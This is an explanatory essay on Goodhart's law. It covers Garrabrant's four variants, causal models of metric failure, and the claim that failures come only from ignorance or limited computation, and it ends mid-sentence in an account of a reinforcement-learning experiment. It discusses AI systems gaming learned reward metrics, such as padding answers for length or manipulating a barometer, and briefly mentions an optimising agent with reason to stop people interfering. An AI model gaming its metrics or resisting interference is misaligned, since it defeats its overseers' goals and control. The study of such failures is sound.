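# Goodhart's law: do metrics fail from ignorance of causes or from limited computation?

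## What does it mean for a metric to fail under optimisation?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it to guide decisions. The law began as a remark about money by Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former chief adviser to the Bank of England. People now apply it to school tests, hospital waiting times, credit scores and machine learning, where the failures look quite different from one another, so it helps to begin with what Goodhart claimed.

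In the early 1970s many central banks wanted to control inflation but had no direct way to do it, so they adopted an intermediate target, the growth of some measure of the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure that had shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes (incomes before any adjustment for inflation), and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode, Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 might have weakened them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had targeted. He therefore remarked at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use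 it for control. He meant this as a humorous throwaway line, and he based it on limited observation and no deeper analysis. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), a paper on statistical scoring models, repeats the wording unchanged.

Most people know a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities. Her immediate subject was examination performance, as Parker, Parsons and Azevedo point out in their glossary entry, *Goodhart's Law*. McIntyre (2000) calls her restatement more succinct and more general than the original, and it is, but it also changes the claim. Goodhart described a relationship between two quantities and a policymaker who hopes to move one by moving the other. Strathern's sentence has only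 one quantity and drops the cautious "tend to". Her word "target" also brings in the people who know about the target and have to hit it, whereas Goodhart's 1975 remark does not explain why the relationship collapses.

Goodhart's later account gives reasons for the failure. People subject to a policy will change their behaviour to meet its target, which economists call the Lucas critique. The authorities may also overlook manipulation so that they can claim success. But Goodhart doesn't say in either wording that the underlying goal suffers. An exam, for example, can stop distinguishing between students even though they learn as much as before.

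### Goal, metric and pressure

The goal, G, is the quantity someone wants to improve, and the metric, M, is the measured quantity they use in its place.

For example, the government set a target for emergency departments in English hospitals to see patients within four hours of admission. The ISRF essay *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* recounts what Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found about how hospital trusts met it. Trusts drafted in extra emergency staff and cancelled scheduled operations elsewhere for the period over which the government measured performance. Managers kept patients waiting in ambulance queues until they were sure of seeing them within four hours of admission. They also put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds. If G is how soon a sick person gets care after reaching the hospital, and M is the share of patients whom staff see within four hours of admission,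 then the ambulance queue raises M without improving G, because the clock starts later but the patient waits just as long.

Optimisation pressure is how hard someone pushes M, for example how many options they search before choosing the one that scores best. If a manager compares two staff rotas and picks the one with the better four-hour figure, that rota probably does get patients seen sooner. A manager whose job depends on the figure, and who considers fifty ideas, is much more likely to come across the ambulance queue, which costs less than another doctor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, express pressure as a threshold c. The person in charge accepts only states of the world in which M is at least c, so a higher c means more pressure.

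A metric M fails when optimising it yields less of the goal G than M gave reason to expect, so that another choice would have been better given what one could have known beforehand. A disappointing outcome alone doesn't show that the metric failed, since a hospital may hire a good doctor who falls ill the following week.

### Garrabrant's four variants

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four separate mechanisms. In MIRI's *New paper*, he illustrates each with an example from basketball. In most of these examples, G is skill at the game and M is height, which helps a player.

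In the regressional variant, choosing the highest value of M also selects for the error in M. If M = G + noise, a case with a very high M probably has both a high G and a lot of favourable noise, so we should expect its G to be lower than its M. Garrabrant's example is that the best basketball player at the time of writing was only 6'3", and that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well. This effect may have contributed to Goodhart's own monetary episode, since the money measure that had looked steadiest when it was chosen had probably been partly lucky, and that luck would not last. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric can avoid this gap between M and G. The gap alone is not a metric failure in the sense above, though, because the highest scorer can have a lower G than its M suggested and still be the best available choice.

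In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes M to extreme values, which occur under conditions where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11" (2.72 m), owed his height to a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A scout could not have predicted this from the heights and skills of ordinary players, because such cases are too rare to noticeably affect the correlation.

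Causal failures happen when someone acts on M to change G, but M does not cause G. Garrabrant imagines someone who wants to be taller, notices that tall people play basketball well, and takes up basketball. Height is now the goal and skill the metric. A question-and-answer text from Lancaster University gives a policy example in which a government tries to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings, but couples marry without rings or have children outside marriage.

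The adversarial variant needs a second party who knows about M and raises it to serve their own, different aims. For example, aspiring professionals might lie about their height. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the adversaries are people scored by a formula, who alter its input data until further changes would no longer be worth it to them.

These variants often occur together, and the adversarial one works through the others. In the ambulance queue, the manager's intervention changes M without changing G. It is adversarial for the minister because the manager is working against the purpose of the target.

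### Seeing and doing

Correlations cannot show why practising basketball doesn't make people taller, because they look the same whichever variable influences the other. A structural causal model specifies the direction of influence. Building one takes three steps, shown here with the example of a barometer.

A causal diagram is a graph whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. For example, a diagram might have three variables: air pressure A, the barometer reading M, and tomorrow's weather G, which is either dry or wet. An arrow runs from A to M because pressure moves the needle, and another runs from A to G because high pressure tends to bring dry weather. There is no arrow between M and G because neither directly affects the other.

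Next, each variable gets a function, a rule that computes its value from the variables whose arrows point into it. The needle's rule might be "high if the pressure is high, low otherwise", and the weather's rule might be "dry if the pressure is high, wet otherwise".

Those rules are too simple, because needles stick and weather depends on much besides pressure. So each variable also gets a random term that covers everything the diagram leaves out. With random terms N₁ and N₂, the rules become M = f(A, N₁) and G = g(A, N₂). Suppose the needle shows the wrong value one day in ten, whatever the pressure, and a dry day follows high pressure 80% of the time and low pressure 30% of the time. Pressure has no arrow into it, so it is purely random, and it is high on half of all days.

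Now compare two mornings. On one, somebody looks at the barometer and sees that it reads high. Given these numbers, the pressure really is high with probability 0.9, and so:

P(dry | M = high) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

On the other morning somebody opens the case and pushes the needle to "high". To model this, cross out the needle's rule, write "M = high" in its place, and leave every other rule as it was. The arrow from A to M disappears along with the rule. The reading now carries no information about the pressure, which is high with its usual probability of one half:

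P(dry | do(M = high)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

That is the chance of a dry day for someone who owns no barometer. The needle is in the same place on both mornings, and the difference between 0.75 and 0.55 comes entirely from how it got there. An intervention is an action that sets a variable to a value instead of observing it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(I = i) means setting the variable I to the value i, as opposed to seeing that I equals i. The effect depends on which variable one sets. If someone could raise the air pressure itself, the chance of a dry day would be P(dry | do(A = high)) = 0.8.

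The same distinction applies to Garrabrant's variants. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that regressional and extremal effects require only selection, meaning choosing among cases by their observed M. A causal effect requires someone to intervene.

The choice of an action depends on how much the agent wants each possible outcome as well as how probable each one is. Utility, U, is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of U over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that action. The standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility.

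Suppose a dry picnic has a utility of 10 for someone, a wet one −15, and an afternoon at home 0. After the person sees a high reading, the expected utility of a picnic is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 15 = 3.75, so they should go. After they push the needle, it is 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 15 = −1.25, so they should stay at home. Someone who pushes the needle and then treats it as a reading will go, expecting 3.75. This is a small but complete example of metric failure, because M gave reason to expect more than the picnic was worth, and anyone who knew how barometers work could have made the better choice beforehand.

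### What can be missing

The picnicker did not know that the needle has no influence on the weather. Many failures, once explained, also look like ignorance of a fact about the world. The government in the Lancaster text did not know, or forgot, that people can marry without rings. A scout who signs the tallest man alive does not know that he has a pituitary disorder.

Someone can have all the facts and still not know what to do. The rules of chess and the position on the board determine which move is best, but nobody can work that out for most positions. The player lacks computation, which is the time and memory to derive what their information already implies. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two invented characters to distinguish a lack of information from a lack of computation. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his head. He may be unsure which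 game he is playing, which is an empirical question, but for any given game he always knows which button presses lead to which results, which is a matter of logic. Emmy, like real people and machines, lives inside the world she is trying to improve, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.

People may also lack a way to measure the goal or write it down. In Strathern's account of universities, for example, auditors examine the institution's provision for education more than the education of students, because provision is far easier to document. A teacher may recognise a good education but be unable to describe it in a form usable in an audit, a contract or a computer program.

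It is arguable whether lacking a measure is really a separate problem from lacking knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant include M in their model because, they argue, a regulator has incomplete knowledge and so cannot act on G itself. On this view, a missing measure is one more missing fact. That seems natural where G has a definite value that no instrument can measure, but less natural for the teacher, who does not obviously lack any fact about her students.

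Their remarks on the causal variant are also mixed. They write that it requires neither uncertainty nor a wrong understanding of the relationships involved, since the regulator's own action changes those relationships. Later in the paper, they attribute causal effects to mistaken or missing understanding, or to a simple lack of foresight. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, still list causality as a central question for anyone trying to make the law precise. One view is that metrics fail only because of ignorance or limited computation. We can test this view by asking whether a metric could still fail for someone who knew all the relevant facts and could work out everything that followed from them.

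## Why might full causal knowledge and unlimited computation prevent every failure?

Someone who knew how each available action affects the goal, and who could do any calculation, would have no reason to aim at a metric, because they could pick the action with the best effect on the goal itself. Mateusz generalises this claim in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a 2025 post written at Convergence Analysis, a research organisation. He credits the post's ideas to Justin Shovelain.

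His key principle is that every Goodhart problem comes from a mistaken view of how the intervention, the goal and the metric affect one another. His broader claim, the reduction, is that only ignorance and computational limits can lead someone who maximises expected utility into such a problem, and he thinks the two blur into one another. The reduction is broader because people can be ignorant of things other than causal relationships. His example is not knowing the right method for inferring what to do.

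### From action to goal to metric

Mateusz arranges the three variables in a chain, I → G → M, in which the intervention affects the goal and the goal affects the metric. For a teacher deciding how to spend lesson time, I is that decision, G is what her pupils learn, and M is their exam score. She can't observe learning directly, so she judges it by the score.

How much the pupils learn also depends on things she doesn't control, such as illness and sleep. Let N be a random term that covers all of these, and let p(n) be the probability that it takes the value n. The rule for learning is then G = g(I, N). If she sets I to i, each value n leads to one definite amount of learning, g(i, n). To find the probability of some amount x, she adds up the probabilities of all the values of N that lead to it:

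P(G = x | do(I = i)) = sum of p(n) over every n with g(i, n) = x

Weighting the utility U(x) of each amount by its probability gives the expected utility of the action:

EU(i) = sum over x of P(G = x | do(I = i)) × U(x)

Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, gives the same formula as the general instruction for a rational agent choosing among actions. She must use the probabilities for setting I to i, not for observing it, or she could make the same mistake as the picnicker who pushed the needle. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the outcome must depend on the option causally, not merely evidentially.

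The teacher calculates EU(i) for every action open to her, without using M, and takes the action with the highest value, i*. Suppose a colleague recommends a different action, i′, because it would produce a higher score. EU(i′) can't be greater than EU(i*), so switching gains nothing in expectation, and it loses something unless the two actions are tied. This isn't a metric failure, because that would require another choice to have been better given what one could have known beforehand.

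She can still use scores as evidence when deciding what to do, without trying to raise them. Suppose tutoring raises learning by 3 for pupils who are behind and by 1 for the others, half the class is behind, and she has time to tutor half the class. If she picks pupils at random, they gain 2 on average. If she first uses a test to find out who is behind and tutors those pupils, they gain 3.

### Tutoring and drilling

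Now give the teacher ten hours to divide between two methods. An hour of tutoring raises learning by 2 and the score by 2. An hour of drilling on old exam questions raises the score by 3 and learning by 0. If she tutors for t hours and drills for the rest, then, leaving out the random terms:

learning = 2t

score = 2t + 3(10 − t) = 30 − t

Each hour she moves from tutoring to drilling raises the score by 1 and lowers learning by 2. The score is highest, at 30, when she only drills, but her pupils then learn nothing. Learning is highest when she only tutors, which brings both learning and the score to 20.

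Suppose that earlier teachers at the school only tutored. In their records, learning and scores rise together point for point, so a plan that would produce a score of 30 seems to produce 30 units of learning. A teacher who trusts the records and aims at the score drills for all ten hours, and her pupils learn nothing when they could have gained 20 units, which is a severe metric failure. A teacher who knows what drilling does looks only at the first line, 2t, which gives learning, and tutors for ten hours. Her pupils score 10 points lower than they could have, but this doesn't matter to her because she wants only learning.

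In the chain I → G → M, the teacher can affect the score only through learning, so if more learning always means a higher score, any method that raises the score must also raise learning. Drilling doesn't fit this chain because it needs an extra arrow straight from I to M. The chain describes an unusually favourable case for a metric, and many failures start with an arrow that it leaves out.

### Where the metric stands

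Shovelain had earlier worked with Jeremy Gillen on the simpler question of where a metric can stand in relation to the goal. They distinguished four positions and named them after family relationships.

A child metric is one that the goal affects. For example, a laboratory judges the quality of water by testing for a few common contaminants. The results are misleading when the water contains a contaminant that the laboratory doesn't test for. If the people who want a good result can choose which chemicals to test for, they will choose ones unlikely to be in the water.

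A parent metric is one that affects the goal. For example, money has some influence on happiness, so a person might pursue money to be happy. This works until more money no longer adds much happiness, while pursuing it uses up free time and damages friendships, which also affect happiness.

Sibling variables have a common cause. For example, an employer hires people who pass a test because the skills that help them pass also help them do the job well. If the questions leak, knowing them in advance becomes a second cause of passing, but it doesn't help people do the job.

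A disconnected metric has no causal link to the goal. The number of pirates has fallen over the past 200 years while the world has warmed, but more pirates would not cool the planet. Some metrics are connected to the goal only remotely, which can be nearly as bad. A government that searched a large dataset for anything correlated with economic growth might end up building as many amusement parks as it could.

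Only the child metric fits the chain I → G → M, but this doesn't weaken the derivation, because EU(i) depends on how the action affects the goal, by whatever route. If the action works through money, P(G = x | do(I = i)) includes the effects of both the money and the lost free time. If the metric is a sibling or is disconnected, raising it may leave the goal unchanged, and the formula accounts for this too.

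Shovelain and Gillen also used the diagrams to suggest looking for a set of metrics that together capture every way one's actions affect the goal. The person who pursues money would also track free time and friendships. If they knew exactly how all three determine happiness, the set would be as good as a direct measure of it, apart from some noise. But they would need the causal diagram to tell whether the set was complete.

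### Three kinds of error, three reasons

If complete knowledge of the model prevents failure, each failure should correspond to some part of the model that the agent got wrong. Mateusz sorts failures by the three components of a structural causal model. An agent can be wrong about the structure (which variables and arrows exist), about a function (how one variable depends on others), or about randomness (how the random terms are distributed). He orders them this way because an agent can't get a function right without knowing which variables belong in it, and mostly can't get the random terms right without knowing the function.

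Structural errors in a causal diagram include leaving out a variable, leaving out an arrow and drawing an arrow that shouldn't be there. Researchers long suspected that amyloid-beta plaques help to drive Alzheimer's disease, and aimed drugs at them. If the plaques are only a symptom, removing them may not help the patient. In the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald looked at where returning American bombers had bullet holes and recommended armour for the places with the fewest, because bombers hit there had mostly not come back. Anyone who armoured the areas with the most holes would have missed an arrow from where a bomber is hit to whether it returns.

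In a functional error, the agent knows what affects what but is wrong about how. For example, doctors used to advise parents to keep small children away from allergens because they assumed that less exposure meant less allergy. But the immune system needs some exposure to foods to develop tolerance to them, so the advice made allergies more likely.

Errors about randomness are sometimes harmless. If the noise is added to the goal, and more of the goal is always better, the best action is the same whatever the distribution of the noise. The distribution matters when the noise interacts with the action. Suppose learning equals i × N, where i is how strict the teacher is and N is +1 for pupils who benefit from strictness and −1 for pupils it harms. How strict the teacher should be then depends entirely on which kind of pupil is more common. Mateusz gives the example of a planner who assumes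 that extremely severe accidents are much rarer than they are and who will, in the long run, prepare too little for the worst ones.

He also gives three reasons why an agent might hold a wrong model when it acts. The model may have been wrong when the agent learned it. It may have been right then but failed to transfer to the time of action, because the world changed in between. Or it would still have been right if the agent's own action had not disturbed the relationships it describes. Each of the three errors can occur for each of the three reasons. For the teacher, the nine combinations might look like this:

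| Error about | Wrong when learned | Failed to transfer | Broken by her own action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | She doesn't know that drilling can raise scores without learning | The exam board starts to reuse old questions, so drilling now raises scores directly | Parents hear about the tutoring and cancel lessons at home, a link that her diagram omits |
| Function | She expects every hour of tutoring to add 2, but the gains shrink after the fifth | A harder syllabus cuts the gain to 1 per hour | Her sessions become so popular that the groups grow and each hour adds less |
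| Randomness | She thinks long absences are rarer than they are | A bad flu winter makes absences more common | Sessions before school tire the pupils, and more of them fall ill |

Mateusz adds a qualification to the last column. Strictly speaking, setting a variable in a causal diagram can't change the diagram. If the teacher's tutoring seems to break the link between tutoring and learning, her diagram was incomplete from the start because it left out the lessons at home. So the third reason is a form of the first, in which the missing part stayed invisible until she acted.

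He also assumes, for simplicity, that the agent first learns only by observation and then acts. Real agents can often experiment as they learn. The teacher could drill one group for a week, tutor another, and give both an exam with unfamiliar questions. She would then see how drilling affects learning, which she could not find out from years of records from teachers who only tutored.

The boundaries between the kinds of error are not always clear. Mateusz lists as functional the old belief that light drinkers are healthier than people who don't drink at all. But much of this apparent benefit disappeared once researchers took into account that many teetotallers have a history of alcohol abuse. Past abuse is a common cause of abstinence and poor health, and leaving out a common cause is a structural error. Some of his other examples involve no metric, such as the belief among astronomers before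 Kepler that planets move in circles at constant speed. The typology classifies mistakes in causal models generally, and metric failures are one possible result of such mistakes.

### Fitting in the four variants

Mateusz argues that the typology can cover the four variants Garrabrant set out in *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The causal variant is a structural error. For example, the government that restricted wedding rings assumed a causal link from rings to births that does not exist. The adversarial variant is a case where the environment has changed between learning and acting.

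The extremal variant becomes a functional error. The scout who signs the tallest man alive uses the wrong function because he extends the usual relationship between height and skill too far. One could equally call the error structural, since his model leaves out the pituitary disorder, but the model is wrong under either label.

The regressional variant, in which choosing the highest M also selects for noise, fits less well. Mateusz reasons that this noise can't be one of the random terms, because no other variable in the diagram affects those. He concludes it must be a direct arrow from the intervention to the metric.

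But selection can favour a random term without affecting it. Suppose two coins are tossed together many times, G is 1 when the first lands heads, the noise is 1 when the second does, and M is their sum. The second coin lands heads only half the time overall but every time M = 2, and selecting those tosses does not change how it landed. A direct arrow from I to M, as in drilling, belongs instead to Garrabrant's causal variant, which he describes as raising the metric through a mechanism that does not involve the goal. The failure from drilling also goes away, as he says causal failures do, if one only selects for high scores. When nobody drills, the pupils with the highest scores have usually learned the most.

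This mistake does little to weaken the reduction, because regressional effects alone don't necessarily lead to a bad choice. Garrabrant advises someone facing only these effects to still choose the option with the highest M. *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on when Goodhart's effect arises at all, reaches the same conclusion for noise that is unrelated to the goal and roughly constant in size. Someone who knew how the noise was distributed would make the same choice but expect less from it.

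### What the derivation assumes

The derivation takes the utility function as given. Suppose the teacher replaces learning with the exam score, so that U depends on M. Every step still holds, and a teacher with complete causal knowledge and unlimited computation now drills for ten hours, knowing that her pupils will learn nothing. If she is making a mistake, it is about what she wants, and no fact about the effects of drilling would correct it.

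Shovelain and Gillen allowed for this kind of mistake, giving the example of a person who pursues money but in fact wants both money and plenty of free time. The key principle of the later post doesn't cover it, because that principle concerns only the relationships between I, G and M. The reduction does cover it, as long as there is a fact about what the person wants that they could be ignorant of.

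In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth says that a utility function covering everything that matters is too complicated to write down and calculate with. A narrow one, such as money, is easy to use but leaves out much of what people care about, and Neth argues that under plausible conditions maximising it eventually makes things worse. Theorems in decision theory show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as preferring a to c if they prefer a to b and b to c, behaves as if they were maximising some utility function, so one might reply that nobody needs to write the function down. Neth answers that this gives very little guidance, because an AI system could obey all the axioms and still kill everyone.

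The derivation also assumes that the person who has the goal is the one who acts. Suppose a head teacher wants the pupils to learn, and pays their teacher according to the pupils' scores. The teacher may know everything about drilling and drill anyway, because she wants the pay. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* draws a similar distinction: a person who takes up dancing as a metric for their own happiness may waste some time, whereas an agent that someone has told to maximise a metric has a reason to stop that person from interfering. Ignorance may still play a part in such cases, for example if the head teacher failed to foresee the drilling, but the formula for EU(i) describes one agent choosing an action to suit its own goal.

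Finally, the model has to include every effect of the action. If parents respond to the tutoring by cancelling lessons at home, P(G = x | do(I = i)) must account for that. The teacher is part of the school she is modelling, so a complete model also has to cover how other people react to her decisions. Knowing "all relevant facts" therefore requires much more than knowing what an hour of tutoring does to an average pupil.

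### Is the reduction true by definition?

Whether full causal knowledge and unlimited computation would prevent every failure depends on what counts as a failure. According to Mateusz, a failure occurs when the change in the goal falls short of our expectations and, on learning this, we see that we should have intervened differently. "Should have" can refer to the best choice given how things turned out, or to the best choice given what the agent could know beforehand.

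Suppose an agent that wants to maximise expected value can choose between a certain gain of 1 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 otherwise. It should take the gamble, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. One time in ten the agent loses 50, which is far below what it expected and worse than the certain gain. With hindsight this counts as a failure, even though the agent knew the exact probabilities and calculated correctly. An agent that takes the gamble ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one such loss.

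So if failure includes bad luck, the reduction is false. Mateusz defines the random terms as irreducible sources of randomness, so in his framework nobody could have known how the gamble would turn out. Saving the reduction by calling this ignorance would mean judging the choice in hindsight, which would excuse foolish choices that happen to turn out well. It seems more sensible to judge a choice by what the agent could have known.

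The *AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, takes this approach. An agent with ideal beliefs may still choose an action that turns out badly, even though it was the best choice given what the agent knew. Flo, in a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, gives an example that could easily be mistaken for a metric failure. An agent faces three slot machines, only one of which pays out, and never sees the results. The probabilities that each machine is the one that pays are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent should play the first machine every time, as if it were certain. It has a 50% chance of being wrong and winning nothing, but no other choice has a higher expected value.

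On this reading, the reduction is very hard to deny, but that raises a different worry, which is that it is true by definition. One action is better than another beforehand if it has a higher expected utility. Full knowledge gives the agent the right probabilities, and unlimited computation lets it find the action with the highest expected utility, so no better action was available. This conclusion doesn't depend on any facts about schools, hospitals or money.

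Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, makes this objection to a closely related claim, that an agent can escape Goodhart's law by representing its uncertainty as probabilities. If we assume that the agent has modelled the possibilities well enough to account for extreme cases and adversaries, we have assumed away every variant of the law. He also points out that if a disappointment counts as predictable only when the agent's own probabilities predict it, an agent that reasons correctly from those probabilities avoids predictable disappointment by definition, even though its estimates might still be too high year after year. The reduction avoids this particular problem because it requires the agent's model to be true, which is a very strong assumption.

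A claim that is true by definition can still be useful. A chess player who loses from a position that was a draw with best play must have made a mistake. This follows from what "a draw with best play" means, yet it gives the player a good reason to review the game. In the same way, the reduction gives someone whose metric has failed a reason to look for the wrong arrow, function or random term. The derivation also indicates that they most need to find out how their actions affect the goal, and that a close correlation between the metric and the goal in past records is no substitute for knowing this.

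The reduction also implies that optimisation is dangerous only when there is something the agent doesn't know or can't work out. The best of fifty options can't have a lower expected utility than the best of two that are among them, so a fully informed agent never does worse by searching further. Suppose the teacher discovers a third method, leaking the exam paper, which raises the score by 50 per hour and lowers learning by 1. The discovery harms her pupils if she is aiming at the score, but if she is aiming at learning and knows what each method does, she ignores it.

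The key principle, that every failure comes from a misunderstanding of causes, is a stronger claim than the reduction, and particular cases could refute it. It implies that in every failure, correcting some causal belief would have changed the agent's choice without changing its utility function. The teacher who trusted the old records fits this description, because she would have tutored if she had known that drilling teaches nothing. But the teacher who put the score in place of learning already knew that. If she too has made a mistake, the key principle is too narrow, and the reduction can cover her case only by counting ignorance of one's own goal as ignorance.

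## How does a mistake about causes make a metric fail?

The teacher who trusted the old records was right that learning and scores had always risen together, but she wrongly assumed they would still do so when she raised the score by a different method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper on language models that optimise a learned score, gives a simpler example. Suppose long answers tend to be better, but only because people with more to say write longer and more useful answers. Padding a short answer would then make it longer without making it better.

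To put numbers on this, let Z be how informative an answer is, M its length and G its quality, all measured as differences from the average. Z follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Length also depends on the writer's style, which adds independent noise with variance 1. Quality depends only on Z:

M = Z + noise

G = 2Z

Anyone who collects many answers can fit a straight line that predicts G from M. Its slope is the covariance of M and G divided by the variance of M, which is 2/2 = 1. So answers of length 3 have an average quality of 3. On average, style and Z each contribute 1.5 to their extra length, and doubling the 1.5 from Z gives a quality of 3.

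Now somebody pads an answer to length 3. As with the barometer needle, cross out the rule for M and write "M = 3" in its place. Z keeps its usual average of 0, and so does G:

E(G | M = 3) = 3

E(G | do(M = 3)) = 0

Z is a confounder, a common cause that makes M and G rise and fall together although neither affects the other. Suppose a writer has time either to pad an answer to length 3 or to do research that sets Z to 1. Research leads to an average length of 1 and a quality of 2. A writer who aims for length will pad, expecting a quality of 3, but will get 0 instead of the 2 that research would have produced.

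The error is harder to notice when the metric has some effect on the goal. Suppose readers like a little more length for its own sake, so that G = 2Z + 0.2M. The observed slope rises to 1.2, but the causal effect of M is only 0.2. Padding to length 3 appears to give 3.6 but actually gives 0.6, while the afternoon of research now gives 2.2. A writer who tries padding and sees a small improvement may conclude that the theory was right.

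More data of the same kind would not help. The case where G = 2Z can produce the same data as a second world, in which length really does produce quality. In the second world, M has variance 2 and G = M + noise, where the noise also has variance 2. M and G have the same means, variances and covariance in both worlds, and for normal distributions these determine how often each pair of values occurs. Even a million pairs of lengths and qualities would not distinguish the worlds, yet do(M = 3) gives an expected quality of 0 in the first and 3 in the second. Padding answers at random and measuring the change in quality would tell them apart. So would measuring Z and comparing answers that are equally informative. Among those, the slope of G on M is 0 if length has no effect, and 0.2 if it has the small effect above.

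### Where the intervention strikes

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three causal effects by which variable the regulator, their word for the person optimising, acts on.

In a shared cause intervention, the regulator sets a common cause of M and G. For example, an editor might brief all the writers so thoroughly that Z is 2 for every answer. Average quality rises to 4, but the remaining differences in length come only from style, so choosing the longest answers no longer improves quality. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, after which scores on two tests probably correlate less than before. They add that the training doesn't make the overall outcome worse.

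In an intermediary intervention, the regulator acts on a variable X between the goal and the metric, in a chain G → X → M. For example, what pupils have learned affects the answers they write, which affect their score. A teacher who corrects the answers before an examiner marks them raises the score without changing what the pupils have learned.

In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the metric M directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. Padding an answer and pushing the barometer needle are also metric manipulation. If the teacher changes only some of the grades, the grades as a whole still carry some information about learning, but less than before.

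This helps explain their puzzling remark that causal effects require neither uncertainty nor a wrong understanding. They use "Goodhart effect" to mean a collapse of the statistical relationship between metric and goal, and an action can cause that collapse whatever the person believes. Their example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to build windmills. Enough windmills in one area will change the wind and make the model wrong there. A regulator who knows this can allow for it and still choose the best number of windmills. The old relationship collapses, but the regulator has made no mistake, so this isn't a metric failure and doesn't count against the reduction.

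Someone can also be wrong about the causes and still get the result they expect. An editor who believes that length produces quality, but only picks answers of length 3 from a pile, gets an average quality of 3 as expected. Manheim and Garrabrant treat such cases separately, because a causal mistake combined with selection can lead only to regressional or extremal effects. The editor's method would fail if all the answers in the pile were about equally informative, because length would then not predict quality. This may be why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that selecting for length gives longer answers that are no better. The paper also expects causal effects to look much like regressional ones in its experiments, so disappointing quality alone would not show which mistake someone had made.

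A metric can also fail when it is a real cause of the goal, as money is for someone who pursues it in order to be happy. *Constructing Goodhart* illustrates this with the old story of Soviet nail factories that were judged by the number of nails they made, and so produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Making more nails of the same size and strength adds economic value, but a factory can also raise the count by making each nail smaller.

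### Metrics that a machine learns

In these examples a person chooses the metric and acts on it, but many metrics in machine learning are learned by a program, and that learning can introduce causal mistakes too. A reward model, for example, learns from people's judgements how to score a language model's answers. If the longer answers in its data tend to be better, it may learn to reward length.

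Majka and colleagues conclude that a model that learns without taking the causal structure into account will end up with a metric misaligned with the true goal. They distinguish three structures. The first is ordinary confounding, as with Z above. The second is "mirror confounding", which they name and present as new. The third is a cascading structure, which they adapt from earlier work. Each structure has a true goal, a metric and covariates (the observed features from which the model learns), and some also have hidden variables.

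This analysis adds covariates to Manheim and Garrabrant's diagrams, in which the regulator acts on one known variable. A learning system may instead rely on any feature that helps it predict, including ones its designers never considered. The result comes from a workshop paper and applies to particular structures, so it supports the view that ignoring causes can misalign a metric but doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

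Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, also treat reward modelling as a causal problem. Two of the persistent difficulties they list are causal misidentification, where a model attributes preferences to the wrong feature, and confounding by users' characteristics. Suppose programmers ask most of the technical questions and also prefer short answers. A reward model could learn that technical questions should get short answers, and then favour a short answer for a beginner who needs a long one.

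A learner can make the same mistake about its task. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes an example from the video game CoinRun, where the player has to pick up a coin that is always on the right. Agents can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. The two aims lead to the same behaviour unless the coin is moved, so more practice on the same levels would not separate them.

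### The dog and the barometer

In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ashton tested whether standard learning algorithms are misled by a metric they can manipulate. In his test environment, a dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk. It can see a barometer and the current weather, but not the air pressure that determines future weather. At each step it can wait, press a button that makes the barometer read high, go out in its coat, or go out without it.

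A walk in the sun without a coat earns 8 points, and a walk in the rain with one earns 4. Wearing the coat in the sun or going without it in the rain loses 8 points, and each step spent waiting or pressing the button loses 1 point. The barometer is right 90% of the time. High pressure brings sun 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain just as often. In the first experiment, the pressure at each step is equally likely to be high or low, whatever it was before.

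After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so a walk without a coat is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 on average. If the reading is high because the dog pressed the button, the chance of sun is 0.5 and the same walk is worth 0 on average. So when the barometer reads low, the dog does best to wait for a genuine high reading.

Ashton compared two algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. DQN learns off-policy, which means that it estimates the value of the best policy from stored experience, including experience it gathered while following other policies. A2C learns on-policy, only from what its current policy does. He trained each algorithm ten times, for 100,000 episodes with DQN and 20,000 with A2C, and evaluated the resulting strategies over 10,000 episodes. As a baseline he repeated the training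 with the pressure visible. In a second experiment, the pressure stayed the same from one step to the next with probability 0.75. The average rewards were:

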